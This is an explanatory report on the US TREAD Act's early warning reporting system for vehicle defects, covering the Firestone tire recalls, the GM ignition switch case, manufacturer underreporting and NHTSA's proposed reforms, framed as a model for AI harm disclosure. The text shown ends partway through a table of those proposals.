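# The TREAD Act's early warning reports as a model for mandatory AI harm disclosure

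## The Firestone tire failures and the law Congress passed in response

The Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act is a United States law that requires makers of vehicles, tires and other vehicle equipment to regularly report injuries, deaths and signs of possible defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA investigates vehicle defects and can order recalls. President Clinton signed the law on 1 November 2000, twelve weeks after Firestone announced a recall of millions of tires whose treads had been peeling off at highway speed, often on Ford Explorer SUVs. Legislators who want AI developers to disclose harm face a problem much like the one Congress faced in 2000, when the companies held most of the evidence and the regulator learned of it late.

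### How defects came to light before 2000

Carmakers and tire makers certified that their own products met federal safety standards, and no agency approved a model before it went on sale. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, a maker that found a safety-related defect had to notify owners and provide a remedy. If the maker would not act, NHTSA could investigate and order a recall.

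Sue Bailey, then the head of NHTSA, described how the agency investigated possible defects in hearings published by the House Commerce Committee (2001). Five investigators in its Office of Defects Investigation screened between 40,000 and 50,000 complaints a year. A suspicious pattern led to a preliminary evaluation of about four months and then, if needed, an engineering analysis of up to a year. The agency then made an initial decision, held a public meeting, made a final decision and, if necessary, sought a court order, though manufacturers nearly always agreed to a remedy before it went that far. The office opened 80 to 100 investigations in a typical year, and more than half ended in recalls.

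NHTSA has to prove that a part is defective, but the legal test is easier to meet than one might expect. A federal appeals court held in 1975, in a case about General Motors wheels, that a part is defective if it suffers "a significant number of failures in normal operation". *Engineering Analysis Report and Initial Decision Regarding EA00-023* (NHTSA, 2001) explains that the agency can prove this from the part's performance record alone, without identifying the engineering fault. A defect case therefore depends on how many failures there are and how that number compares with those for similar products.

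NHTSA had few such counts. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General sampled 59 investigations from 1998 for its *Review of the Office of Defects Investigation* (2002) and found 483 complaints in NHTSA's database, compared with 5,235 in the manufacturers' databases.

### How a tread comes off

A steel-belted radial tire has two stacked belts of rubber-coated steel cord under the tread. Rubber sticks poorly to steel, so makers plate the cords with brass, but the cut ends at the edge of each belt stay bare. Strain is also greatest at the edge of the upper belt. Small cracks start there, spread around the tire and grow inward between the belts, while heat and age weaken the rubber. If the cracks grow large enough, the tread and upper belt can tear away together, most often at high speed, when centrifugal force is greatest. Engineers call this a belt-leaving-belt separation,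 and it can happen while the tire still holds air.

Losing the tread changes the tire's sideways stiffness and makes the vehicle less stable, especially if the tire is on a rear wheel. Whether the vehicle then crashes depends a good deal on its type. NHTSA found in Firestone's claims files that about 10% of tread separation claims on SUVs involved a crash, compared with 2.3% on pickups. Two thirds of the SUV crashes were rollovers.

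The failures also came well after the tires were sold. Tires from Firestone's plant in Decatur, Illinois, began to fail in significant numbers after one to two years of use, those from Wilson, North Carolina, after two to three, and those from Joliette, Quebec, after three to four.

### Who knew what before May 2000

Firestone began making the tires at the start of the 1990s, first the ATX line and then the Wilderness AT. By the time NHTSA opened an investigation on 2 May 2000, four organisations each had part of the record of tire failures.

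| Holder | Warning data | How it reached NHTSA | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firestone | 193 injury claims, 2,288 property damage claims, 66 lawsuits | On request, after the investigation opened | Office of Inspector General |
| Ford | Complaints from abroad since July 1997; tire replacement campaigns in the Middle East, Southeast Asia and South America, eventually covering about 46,000 vehicles | Ford disclosed the campaigns in summer 2000 | NHTSA |
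| State Farm, the largest US car insurer | 21 failures by July 1998, 14 of them on Explorers; 45 more by 1999 | One e-mail, then phone calls | House Commerce Committee |
| NHTSA | 46 reports over nine years, to the end of 1999 | Its own complaint database | House Commerce Committee |

Firestone received its first claim over a US crash in October 1993, and the first fatal crash it heard of happened in April 1995. The Senate Commerce Committee's report on the *Motor Vehicle and Motor Vehicle Equipment Defect Notification Improvement Act* (2000) cited a Firestone document in which warranty claims on one ATX model rose from 42 in 1995 to 279 in 1997. Lawsuits did little to publicize the problem. The Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group that later sued both Ford and Firestone, writes in *Ford Explorer-Firestone Tire* that the two companies were settling cases under gag orders.

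Ford learned of the tire failures from the Gulf, where a Ford dealership in Saudi Arabia asked in a 1998 letter whether there had to be a fatality before anyone acted. Ford began replacing tires in the region between July and September 1999 (official accounts differ on the month). According to a memo that the subcommittee chairman, Billy Tauzin, read out at the House hearing, Firestone's lawyers had "major reservations" about notifying customers there because they believed the US Department of Transportation would then have to be told. They were wrong. NHTSA's regulations did not cover actions taken abroad, so Ford did not have to report the replacements to the agency.

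The two companies also looked for the same problem in the United States. In late 1999 they began collecting tires from dealers in four southwestern cities. They collected 243 and cut open seven, six of which had internal separations. Firestone still told Ford in April 2000 that the tires "performed as expected", and Ford was about to close its inquiry when NHTSA opened one.

An NHTSA staff member reviewed State Farm's e-mail warning and filed it, but the agency has no record of the insurer's calls. Insurance Journal (2000) reported that Firestone denied ever receiving a formal report from State Farm. Bailey defended the agency's decision, arguing that Firestone had made about 47 million of the tires, that every kind of tire sometimes fails, and that a few dozen reports over nine years did not stand out.

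That defence describes a circular problem. NHTSA needed to see a trend before it opened an investigation, but the trend was in records of claims and lawsuits that it could require a company to hand over only during an investigation. A television report helped the agency get past this problem. On 7 February 2000, KHOU in Houston broadcast a report on fatal crashes involving the tires, and new complaints followed from viewers, other journalists and plaintiffs' lawyers.

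Missing data were only part of the problem. Bailey conceded to Tauzin that NHTSA could have begun an initial assessment in July 1998 if someone had seen a trend in State Farm's message. Another subcommittee chairman, Fred Upton, said that by the end of 1998 the agency's own database of fatal accidents already contained records of 29 deaths in Explorers with these tires. The Office of Inspector General noted that Congress criticized the agency both for having too little data and for not using the data it had.

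### The recalls and the count of deaths

When the investigation opened, NHTSA knew of 90 reports, including 33 crashes and four deaths. By 1 August it knew of 21 deaths, and three days later it suggested a recall. On 9 August Firestone announced that it would recall all ATX tires of one size and the Wilderness AT tires of that size made in Decatur. The recall covered 14.4 million tires, of which the company thought 6.5 million were still on the road. By the end of the month the agency had 1,400 complaints and reports of 88 deaths. Most of that increase was due to publicity, which led people to report crashes from earlier years.

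Firestone refused to go further. In May 2001 Ford offered to replace every Wilderness AT tire on its vehicles, about 13 million of them. In October NHTSA issued an initial decision that Wilderness AT tires of two sizes, made to Ford's specifications before May 1998 and mounted on SUVs, had a safety defect. The cutoff reflects a design change in spring 1998, when Firestone thickened the belt wedge, a strip of rubber between the belt edges that holds back cracks. The newer tires had not been in use long enough for anyone to know whether the change had worked. Firestone soon agreed to recall the older tires, about 2.8 million of which were still in use, according to the Center for Auto Safety.

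The death toll varies by source. Firestone's claims database linked 74 deaths to the recalled and suspect tires as of March 2001, while NHTSA's complaint database, which drew on all sources, linked 192 to them by September. The most often quoted figure, 271 deaths in the United States, appears in a Reuters-based report by Just Auto from the time NHTSA closed the Explorer matter. All three figures count deaths in crashes that someone attributed to the tires, but nobody established the cause of each crash.

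### The tire or the vehicle

Firestone accepted some of the blame. In its December 2000 analysis, it attributed the failures partly to the design of the tire's shoulder and weak adhesion between the belts in tires from Decatur. It also blamed the Explorer's weight and the low tire pressure Ford recommended, 26 pounds per square inch. In May 2001, Firestone asked NHTSA to investigate the Explorer. It argued that tread separation was a "generally benign" event that drivers should survive, but that the Explorer was too hard to control afterwards. Ford answered that the tires ran hot and their belts separated too easily, and cited the Explorers it had sold with Goodyear tires as evidence.

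The strongest evidence in the case is the comparison with Goodyear tires. Ford fitted Explorers from model years 1995 to 1997 with roughly 2.4 million tires of the same size from each company and recommended the same pressure for both. NHTSA counted 486 tread separation claims for the Firestones and one for the Goodyears. The agency also had more than 300 tires scanned with shearography, a laser technique that reveals hidden separations, and graded the damage in seven stages. About 30% of the worn Firestones had reached one of the four worst stages. Only one tire from a competitor had, and it was at the mildest of those four.

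Firestone objected that claims on the tires it had not recalled were "extremely low", and much lower than on those it had. NHTSA replied that the company was comparing newer tires with older ones. The newer tires looked safer in a raw count of claims because they had had less time to fail. Measured over the same span of production at the same plants, they had done as badly as the recalled tires or worse.

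NHTSA compared how often a lost tread led to a crash on Explorers and on other SUVs. The rates were nearly the same, at 9.6 crashes per 100 claims for Explorers and 9.4 for the others. In February 2002 the agency therefore refused Firestone's request to investigate the Explorer, and its new administrator, Jeffrey Runge, said that Explorers did not "stand out from other SUVs" in their handling after a tread separation, as Modern Tire Dealer reported in *NHTSA denies Bridgestone/Firestone's request to open Ford Explorer investigation* (2002).

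This second finding is narrower than the first. The claims comparison rests on only 24 crashes of other SUVs, and NHTSA called the data limited. The comparison is also with SUVs alone, which roll over more readily than cars do; rollovers accounted for 62% of SUV deaths in 2000. The Center for Auto Safety maintains that Ford rejected a wider track that its engineers had recommended in the 1980s. NHTSA accepted part of Firestone's argument, agreeing that heavier loads and lower tire pressures helped explain why the tires failed more often on Explorers than on Ford's Ranger pickup. But the law requires the tire maker to recall a defective tire, whatever vehicle it is mounted on.

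### What Congress wrote

Congress passed the TREAD Act on 11 October 2000, before any of these findings and five weeks after the first hearing. In the law review article *Don't TREAD on Me*, McDonald accuses Congress of rushing to have something "pro-consumer" in time for the elections. The haste shows in how much the Act leaves to NHTSA, which had until 30 June 2002 to write the early warning rule.

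The Act fixes some of that rule's content. Manufacturers must report claims for deaths and serious injuries, aggregate statistics on property damage, and any recall, customer satisfaction campaign or other activity that involves repairing or replacing products. They must also report every incident they have actual notice of in which a possible defect is "alleged or proven" to have killed or seriously injured someone. Because an allegation is enough, a company cannot withhold a report on the ground that it disputes the claim. NHTSA may also ask for any other data that could help identify defects, and most of the detailed reporting duties rest on that power.

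The Act directly addresses Ford's silence about the Gulf. A manufacturer that decides on a safety recall or other safety campaign abroad must tell NHTSA within five working days if it sells an identical or "substantially similar" product in the United States. The same deadline applies when a foreign government orders the campaign.

Several clauses protect manufacturers. NHTSA may not require records of information that a manufacturer does not possess, so a company need not report on data it never collects. The agency also may not impose "unduly burdensome" requirements. It must weigh the cost of compliance against its own ability to use the data meaningfully, so it has a weaker case for requesting data if it has poor software and few analysts. To keep the data from going unused, Congress also required NHTSA to specify in the rule how it would review and use what it received. The Act bars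 disclosure of early warning information under one section of the existing law unless disclosure would help carry out the provisions on notices and recalls, and this restriction later led to litigation.

The TREAD Act raised the maximum penalty for a related series of violations from under $1 million to $15 million, with fines for reporting failures of up to $5,000 per violation per day. That maximum is still small compared with the cost of a recall like Firestone's. The Congressional Research Service's *Firestone Tire Recall* cites one investment bank's estimate of between $719 million and $2.7 billion for the recall and lawsuits. A company weighing only the civil fine could therefore still find it cheaper not to report a problem.

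Criminal liability was meant to change that calculation. A person who falsifies or withholds required information with the specific intent to mislead the government about a defect that has caused death or serious injury faces up to 15 years in prison. A safe harbor protects anyone who did not know at the time that the violation would result in such an accident and who corrects the report within a reasonable time. Prosecutors can act only at the request of the Secretary of Transportation. The rival Senate bill would have gone further by punishing executives who knowingly sold dangerously defective vehicles that later killed or gravely injured someone, but Congress chose instead to punish lying to the regulator. FindLaw's *Are Criminal Remedies the Right Way to Avoid a Repeat* questions relying even this much on criminal law over civil remedies.

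Congress did not require insurers to report, although an insurer had given NHTSA its clearest early warning. It asked only for a study of whether insurers' claims data would be useful. NHTSA concluded that some of the data might be useful, such as records of fires that did not follow a crash.

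## What manufacturers must report and how the agency uses it

NHTSA published the early warning rule in July 2002, and manufacturers first had to report for the third quarter of 2003. The Center for Auto Safety's *49 CFR Part 579* reproduces the federal regulation containing the rule, with amendments up to 2015.

### Who reports

How much a company must report depends on what it makes and how many it sells in the United States. A company that makes or imports at least 5,000 light vehicles a year (cars, SUVs, vans and pickups rated at up to 10,000 pounds when loaded) files a full report every quarter. The same threshold applies to motorcycles, trailers and heavier trucks, but it is 500 for ambulances and fire trucks and 100 for buses. Every maker of child seats reports in full. Tire makers report in full on tire lines with annual production of at least 15,000, counting each product code and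 plant separately, and report only deaths and injuries for smaller lines.

Most other companies, including small carmakers and nearly all parts suppliers, report only fatal incidents. NHTSA explained why in *Reporting of Information and Documents About Potential Defects* (2002), the notice announcing the final rule. It did not want more data than it could usefully review, and it feared that reports from many small firms would distract staff from defects affecting far more vehicles.

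NHTSA first set the threshold at 500 vehicles in each category. A truck equipment trade group, a waste equipment trade group and the bus maker Gillig asked the agency to raise it to 10,000 or, failing that, 2,500. They argued that many firms making more than 500 vehicles a year are small businesses. NHTSA refused because its investigations of such firms had led to recalls, but it promised to adjust the threshold if their reports proved of little value. In 2009 it raised the threshold to 5,000 for most vehicles and lowered it to 100 for buses.

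NHTSA also deliberately required less of parts suppliers. A car at the time had 10,000 to 14,000 parts, and NHTSA reasoned that an owner would complain to the carmaker, usually without knowing who had made the part that failed. The drawback is that when a supplier sells the same part to several carmakers, each carmaker reports its own share of the failures, while the supplier, which may know about all of them, reports only those linked to a death.

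### What goes into a quarterly report

A full report from a vehicle maker contains six kinds of data.

| Data stream | What it covers | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Vehicles built, by model and model year | Aggregate count |
| Death and injury claims and notices | Demands for compensation, and other documents that blame a possible defect for the harm | Incident-level report |
| Property damage claims | Demands over damage to property other than the failed product itself | Aggregate count |
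| Consumer complaints | Expressions of dissatisfaction and accounts of problems, other than claims | Aggregate count |
| Warranty claims | Repairs and refunds the maker paid for, including goodwill payments | Aggregate count |
| Field reports | Written accounts of failures from staff, dealers and fleet operators | Aggregate count, plus copies of assessments by the maker's own staff and representatives |

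For each incident involving a death or injury, the company reports the vehicle's model, model year and identification number, the date and the state or country, the number of people killed or injured, and codes for up to five components that allegedly contributed. The report does not describe what happened. NHTSA has not defined "injury" for this purpose, so the data do not distinguish a bruise from a broken spine. If an injured person dies after the company has filed, the company does not have to correct the entry.

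Light-vehicle makers sort their data into 25 categories, from steering (code 01) to rear-view cameras (code 28), with separate codes for fire and rollover. Some categories are broad. The electrical system code covers the battery, alternator, fuses, main wiring and ignition switch, so a rise in that count could come from any of them. A death or injury report can also carry code 98 for a component not on the list, or code 99 when the claim does not identify one. The aggregate counts for vehicles have no equivalent codes, so a complaint about an unlisted part is counted only if there was a fire or rollover.

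Each report covers the current model year and the nine before it, or five years in all for tires and child seats. When NHTSA wrote the rule, the reporting periods for vehicles and tires matched the periods in which manufacturers had to provide free recall remedies. In 2015, Congress extended the free-remedy period for vehicles to 15 years, but the reporting period was still ten years in 2025.

The reporting duty also covers a company's corporate relatives, because NHTSA defines "manufacturer" to include parent companies, subsidiaries and affiliates. The industry objected strongly. Nissan and the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, a trade group, argued that the agency was extending the rule to foreign companies with no connection to the United States. General Motors said that the definition would cover about 1,000 unrelated subsidiaries. NHTSA replied that under a narrower definition, a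 company could leave a foreign recall unreported because the records were with a subsidiary that neither built nor imported the American version of the car. But it limited the search to places where a company normally keeps such records, so Honda, for example, does not have to search the files of its lawn mower business.

NHTSA proposed treating a manufacturer's outside lawyers as part of the manufacturer, but dropped the idea after no commenter supported it. The agency was worried because claims often arrive with few details, and a company need not report a claim that doesn't identify the make, model and model year. The final rule instead requires a company that has a death or injury claim without those details to try to get them from any outside lawyer handling the case.

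The company uploads its data through a web portal, following the steps on NHTSA's *Early Warning Reporting* page. Most of the data are due 60 days after the quarter ends, and copies of field reports are due 15 days after that. A claim that arrives on 1 January may not reach the agency until about the start of June. A company required to file in full must tell NHTSA if it received nothing to report, and it must use the same model names every quarter so that NHTSA can follow trends.

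According to NHTSA's *Compendium for Early Warning Reporting for Manufacturers of Motor Vehicles* (2003), a compliance guide, the agency keeps confidential the data on warranty claims, complaints and field reports, and production figures for everything except light vehicles. Outsiders can therefore use the reports to calculate the rate of injury claims for a car but not for a motorcycle.

### Foreign recalls and messages to dealers and owners

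Manufacturers of any size must also tell NHTSA within five days about a safety recall or campaign abroad, a requirement Congress wrote with Ford's tire replacements in the Gulf in mind. For vehicles, the duty applies when the foreign model is "substantially similar" to an American one, for example because the two share a platform, meaning the same basic structure. Vehicle makers send NHTSA a list of such matches every November. A company need not report a foreign recall if it has already begun one at least as broad in the United States for the same reason, or if the faulty part does a different job in the American models.

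Manufacturers must also send NHTSA a copy of any message about a defect that goes to more than one dealer or owner, "whether or not such defect is safety-related". A bulletin telling dealers how to repair an engine that stalls would count, even if the company did not consider the stalling a safety problem. These copies are due within five working days of the end of each month. NHTSA receives about 17,600 copies and 262 reports of foreign campaigns a year, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2025).

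### Why a claim is enough

A manufacturer must report a death or injury claim before anyone has shown that its product was at fault. The rule defines a claim as a written request or demand for relief, "regardless of any denial or refusal to pay it". Lawsuits, letters demanding money and settlements all count. So does an insurer's demand to recover what it paid a policyholder, which means some of insurers' evidence reaches NHTSA even though Congress did not require them to report. A document that makes no demand is a notice, unless it is a news article. The manufacturer must report a notice only if it alleges or proves that a possible defect caused the death or injury.

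If companies had to report only proven defects, the reports would come too late to prompt investigations, which is their purpose. Companies would also decide for themselves which claims had merit.

Requiring reports this early produces false alarms. A driver who skidded on ice may blame the brakes, and a lawyer may sue the carmaker before anyone has inspected the car. NHTSA collects all such claims and has its own staff sort them.

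Reports can also come long after a crash, because the deadline runs from the date the company receives the claim. Eric Hein, who has petitioned NHTSA over the lack of side guards on truck trailers, told the agency that manufacturers had failed to report seven fatal crashes. NHTSA found that at most one should have been reported. Four of the trailers were too old, one case showed no sign that the manufacturer had ever received a claim, and another lacked enough detail about the trailer. The remaining crash happened in 2017, and the lawsuit came about 27 months later. Fatal crashes can therefore go unreported for years, or permanently, without anyone breaking the rule.

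### From a report to a recall

An invented example shows how NHTSA uses the data. Two car models went on sale in the same year, and their makers have since received these injury claims:

| Model | Injury claims | Vehicles produced | Claims per 100,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 400,000 | 3 |
| B | 9 | 60,000 | 15 |

Model A has more claims, but Model B's nine claims amount to a rate five times as high. At A's rate, B would have had about two claims. A screener can calculate these rates only because manufacturers also report production, which serves as the exposure figure.

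Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand comparisons, but NHTSA makes many comparisons. It receives reports from about 41 large makers of light vehicles. Even if each sold only one model, ten model years and 25 codes would give more than 10,000 combinations to check, so some will stand out without having a defect. Production is also an imperfect measure of use, since it counts a scrapped car the same as a taxi that is on the road all day.

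Suppose most of B's claims carry the steering code. Warranty counts might have pointed to the problem earlier, because a part can fail many times before anyone is hurt. NHTSA runs a statistical test for unusual jumps in these counts. *Proposed Improvements to Early Warning Reporting Data*, the agency's 2023 report to Congress, explains that the test produces false alarms. When a manufacturer offers free repairs to every owner of a model, those repairs count as warranty claims and often set off the test, even though they show how many owners came in rather than how many parts failed.

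The next step is a letter asking B's maker for the claims themselves, police reports, data from the cars' crash recorders and the company's own assessment of the cause. NHTSA sent such letters for every fatal incident that manufacturers reported for 2021, but for only 18% of the incidents with injuries and no deaths. At that rate it would ask about one or two of B's nine claims. NHTSA is more likely to ask about incidents that owners have already complained to it about, and it also considers the component code. If a letter arrives before the company has finished or even begun its own investigation, the answer may be incomplete.

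The documents suggest that B's power steering cuts out without warning. A screener searches owners' complaints, field reports and other injury reports for the same fault and finds 15 more incidents. That makes 24 among 60,000 vehicles, or 40 per 100,000. The screener checks whether failures are becoming more common and places the problem on a risk matrix, a grid with severity on one axis and frequency on the other. A fairly rare loss of steering can therefore rank above a common rattle. NHTSA uses the resulting score to set priorities and decide whether to investigate.

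The frequency will be too low if the production figure includes vehicles without the suspect part. If only 20,000 of the Model Bs have the suspect steering motor, the true rate is 120 per 100,000, three times what the screener calculated. Carmakers break down production by model, model year, vehicle type, platform and fuel, but not by engine, assembly plant or individual part.

B's score is high enough that NHTSA opens an investigation. From here the procedure is much the same as it was before 2000. The early warning reports helped the agency decide where to look, but they contain mostly allegations, so NHTSA still has to establish that the steering fails in a significant number of cars. If NHTSA establishes this, B's maker will probably agree to a recall, and the agency can order one if the maker refuses.

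### What reporting costs

In February 2025 NHTSA estimated that 273 manufacturers a year report under Part 579, including its provisions on foreign recalls and messages to dealers. It estimated that they spend a combined 51,327 hours on reporting, at a labor cost of $2,776,148, or about 188 hours and $10,200 per company. About two thirds of the hours go to maintaining computer systems. Large carmakers have the heaviest burden, each spending an estimated 347 hours a year on that task alone, compared with 86.5 hours for a maker of trailers or tires.

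These totals rest on assumptions about how long each task takes. NHTSA assumes that processing a death or injury report takes five minutes, including three minutes of a lawyer's time. It assumes 15 minutes for answering an NHTSA letter requesting documents, which looks low for a reply that may include police reports, crash data and an engineering assessment. The number of these letters has risen from 190 a year in the previous estimate to 1,719. But even if each reply took ten hours, the total would rise by only about a third. None of the public comments on the notice disputed the estimates.

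The figures do not include the government's work. Manufacturers send NHTSA about 106,000 copies of field reports a year, in no fixed format, and agency staff have to review and code each one by hand.

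## What early warning reports have caught and missed

There is no reliable count of the investigations or recalls that early warning reports have started. NHTSA told auditors in 2015 that it had conducted 1,060 defect investigations over the previous decade, resulting in 1,889 recalls, but it did not say how many began with a manufacturer's report. Most investigations draw on several sources, so it would be hard to say how much the reports contributed. Damavandi and Astvansh (2024) found so little data on why NHTSA opens investigations that they compiled their own by hand, covering 187 manufacturers from 2009 to 2021.

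Early warning reports have contributed to individual investigations. NHTSA recently opened an investigation into burns from side air bags in 2021 to 2026 Ford Explorers, based on eight complaints from owners and four early warning injury reports. That is a small number of cases, and the agency might not have investigated with half the evidence.

The Volpe National Transportation Systems Center, a research arm of the Department of Transportation, helped NHTSA evaluate the system in 2008. The center rated non-dealer field reports, which are written by a manufacturer's staff and representatives about failures, the most important data. But it could not tell whether NHTSA's statistical tests of the aggregate counts worked, because it had limited its review to avoid burdening the agency and manufacturers with requests for information.

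### The General Motors ignition switch

In February 2014 General Motors (GM) began recalling cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of the "run" position if the driver's knee touched the key ring or the car hit a bump. The engine would then stall, the power steering and power brakes would fail, and the air bags would not inflate in a crash. GM eventually recalled 8.7 million vehicles in the United States. By June 2015 its compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths and 229 injuries.

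From 2003 to 2013, GM sent NHTSA about 15,600 non-dealer field reports and 2,000 death and injury reports on the recalled models. About 90 of the death and injury reports involved a death. These totals cover every kind of fault, but some of the documents described the switch fault exactly. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts To Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns* (2015) traces what happened to those documents.

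| When NHTSA received it | Document | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| March 2005 | A GM employee's report that a Chevrolet Cobalt stalled on a highway when a knee hit the key holder | GM coded it "engine and engine cooling" |
| February 2007 | A GM bulletin telling dealers that keys could turn by accident | GM coded it "steering" |
| May 2007 | A GM employee's report of the same fault in a Pontiac Solstice | GM coded it "electrical" |
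| June 2007 | A Wisconsin state trooper's report on a fatal Cobalt crash, naming the switch as the likely reason the air bags failed | GM had coded the crash as involving no listed component; two NHTSA employees read the report and neither noted the link |
| 2012 to 2013 | 13 field reports on Cobalt air bags that may have involved the switch | NHTSA's software could not read most of them; staff reviewed one |

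No code existed for an ignition switch, so the evidence was scattered across other codes, and anyone looking for a pattern under one of them would have found only a fraction of the cases. NHTSA's contractors made this worse by misfiling some owners' complaints. When one driver reported that a Saturn Ion had shut off twice at 65 miles per hour, a contractor filed the complaint under headlight switches.

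Two NHTSA employees had the trooper's report, so coding doesn't explain what happened to it. The trooper had searched the agency's website and found five complaints about Cobalt switches turning off, and the crash recorder showed the switch in the "accessory" position. One of the employees, an air bag investigator, noticed the switch's position but decided that the air bags had failed because of the long delay between the first and final impacts. NHTSA's crash investigators had identified the switch as a possible cause in April 2007, but the defects office told the auditors that its staff never reviewed the investigators' report.

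The staff did not know enough about air bags to see what a stalled engine had to do with them. Three of the screeners who handled air bag cases had no training in the subject, and the agency had originally hired one of them to review child seats.

NHTSA came close to investigating the Cobalt's air bags in 2007. An early warning analyst flagged them in March, and in September a screener proposed investigating them along with the Ion's, citing 29 crashes, 11 injuries and four deaths. A panel of managers rejected the proposal in November without recording why. Staff later said the panel had blamed unbelted drivers and cars leaving the road. The air bag investigator had also argued that complaints were no more frequent than for similar cars. The panel asked for someone to watch for new cases, but the screener assigned to do so left NHTSA in 2008 and nobody took over.

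In a letter to the inspector general, the Center for Auto Safety (2014) compared this decision with the 39 air bag investigations that NHTSA had opened since 2000. The agency had opened 26 of them with fewer than ten complaints, and only three involved a death at the time. It opened one in 2012 because a single owner complained that an air bag had cut someone's ear.

Early warning data could have corrected the investigator's impression. In 2011 NHTSA compared 22 models with possible air bag problems. The Cobalt ranked 15th in complaints from owners, but in manufacturers' reports it ranked fourth for fatal incidents and second for injuries. Half of the eight screeners who proposed investigations told the auditors that they were less likely to use early warning data because quarterly reports arrived months late. In this case the delay did harm mainly by giving screeners a reason to rely on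 complaints, since even a report six months old in 2005 would have come more than eight years before the recall.

The defects office also could not tell whether a worrying score was due to chance. It ran four statistical tests on the manufacturers' data, but it had not consistently worked out what scores to expect from cars without defects. One test gave different results when it was rerun on the same data, which its developer said should not happen. Some of the staff who interpreted the scores had no background in statistics.

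The 13 late field reports show how fragile the process was. In 2012 GM began sending most of its documents as .docx files, a format that NHTSA did not list as accepted and that its filtering software could not read. NHTSA staff noticed the problem only after the recall.

The reporting rule's share of the blame is debatable. The Center for Auto Safety says more specific codes, such as one for air bags that fail to inflate, would have given NHTSA better information. That seems right, but the agency already had the trooper's report and chose not to investigate. The Center thought 19 death claims from 2004 to 2007 might involve the switch, and NHTSA had also asked GM for the documents behind 17 of them.

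NHTSA accepted all 17 of the auditors' recommendations. By November 2016 it had completed 12, according to a letter to the Senate from the DOT Office of Inspector General (2016). It had given manufacturers a template for field reports, drawn up a training plan and required screeners to check each quarter's reports against other safety data. But it had concluded that the early warning data could not support criteria for statistical significance. If that is correct, NHTSA can use the counts to decide where to look, but not to show that a high number is due to more than chance.

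### Claims that never reached NHTSA

GM did send its reports, but the director of NHTSA's defects office told the auditors that the agency relied on an "honor system" for the completeness of the data. NHTSA had the power to inspect manufacturers' records for compliance and had never used it. It could also request the documents behind aggregate counts, but those requests fell from an average of 23 a year in 2006–2009 to four in 2010–2014. Staff said that some companies wrote "strange odor" in field reports to avoid the word "fire".

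Honda was the largest known offender at the time of the audit. Two NHTSA employees called the company in late 2011 or early 2012 about death and injury incidents that did not match its early warning reports. Honda never fully explained the discrepancy, and NHTSA did not press the matter. In October 2014 Honda disclosed that it had left out about 1,700 death and injury claims, going back to 2003. It blamed data entry and programming errors and an overly narrow reading of the rule. In January 2015 it agreed to pay $70 million, half for the missing claims and half for failing to report certain warranty claims and customer satisfaction campaigns. Each half was the maximum penalty, which Congress had raised from $15 million to $35 million.

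A large maker of recreational vehicles got away with not filing the required reports for even longer. NHTSA discovered this in November 2004 but did not investigate until September 2014, and only because it suspected a problem with a recall. The company blamed internal miscommunication and a software failure.

Comparing companies' filing rates might have exposed some of the gaps in reporting. *Elective Warning Reports Redux*, an analysis by the safety consultancy Safety Research & Strategies, shows that GM filed one death or injury report for every 1,524 vehicles it sold from 2004 to 2013. Chrysler filed one for every 4,167 vehicles in 2004–2008 and one for every 8,329 in 2009–2013. The difference was reason enough to ask why, though it doesn't prove a violation, since the companies sold different vehicles to different buyers. In December 2015 Fiat Chrysler agreed to pay $70 million for failing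 to report early warning data. Underreporting also distorts comparisons between models, because a company that reports every claim looks more dangerous than one that doesn't.

Congress then created rewards for insiders who come forward. A Senate committee approved the bill in February 2015 (Wilson, 2026, *US Senate Approves Auto Industry*), and it became law that December. Employees and contractors of manufacturers, parts suppliers and dealers can receive 10% to 30% of the money the government collects if their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. NHTSA made its first award in November 2021, paying more than $24 million to Kim Gwang-ho, a former Hyundai engineer who had reported that Hyundai and Kia were too slow to recall cars with faulty engines. That case concerned late recalls, but a whistleblower could also expose missing early warning reports.

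### The dispute over secrecy

Outsiders might have caught some of these problems if they had been able to see the data. In 2003 NHTSA decided to keep warranty claims, complaints and field reports confidential, but not claims for deaths, injuries and property damage. Manufacturers had argued that rivals could use the confidential data to learn which parts failed and what repairs cost, which they would otherwise have to learn from their own experience. They also thought that comparisons would mislead the public, because a maker with a generous warranty pays more claims and one that makes it easy to complain receives more complaints.

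Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, sued NHTSA for the data in 2004. The Rubber Manufacturers Association, which represented tire makers, joined the case to argue for more secrecy. It claimed that the TREAD Act's restriction on disclosure exempted all early warning data, including reports of deaths, from the Freedom of Information Act.

A federal district court ruled in 2006 that NHTSA could declare whole categories of data confidential but had not given the public a proper chance to comment. NHTSA proposed the categories again that year. According to the Department of Transportation's summary of the proposal, NHTSA would also withhold the last six characters of vehicle identification numbers to protect people's privacy. NHTSA adopted the rule in 2007. In 2008, a federal appeals court rejected the tire makers' argument that the TREAD Act exempted the data from the Freedom of Information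 Act.

While the dispute went on, NHTSA released almost none of the claims data, not even the kinds it had decided were public. Whitfield (2006), in *NHTSA's Secret Data and Ford Explorers in Fatal, Post-recall, Tire-related Crashes*, describes one consequence. Federal records of fatal crashes showed 81 deaths in Explorers with reported tire failures in 2000, 25 in 2002 after the recalls, and 53 in 2004. The increase might have been caused by another bad tire, or by older vehicles and police officers who had learned to look for tire failures. Whitfield could not find out because the crash records do not identify the tire's make or model, details the early warning reports were supposed to include.

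The claims data are now public but hard to use. The Center for Auto Safety had to assemble GM's 22,463 death and injury reports from separate quarterly files. About 60% of them listed the air bags, but none showed whether an air bag had failed to inflate or gone off without a crash. The GM employees' descriptions of knees hitting keys were in field reports, which outsiders still cannot see.

### NHTSA's proposals and the industry's reply

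Congress ordered NHTSA in 2021 to study how well the reports worked. In its May 2023 report, NHTSA concluded that the most effective data were copies of non-dealer field reports, claims for deaths, injuries and property damage, foreign recalls, and messages to dealers and owners. Aggregate counts of complaints and field reports were the least useful and a heavy burden on manufacturers. This is the agency's own judgment, and it did not publish a count of the defects each kind of data revealed. But the judgment fits the GM case, where the best evidence was in documents about single events.

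NHTSA listed 24 changes, most of which would move the system towards incident-level reports.

| Subject | Current rule | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Death and injury claims | Quarterly, with component codes | Monthly, with a description, the severity of injuries and copies of any investigation |
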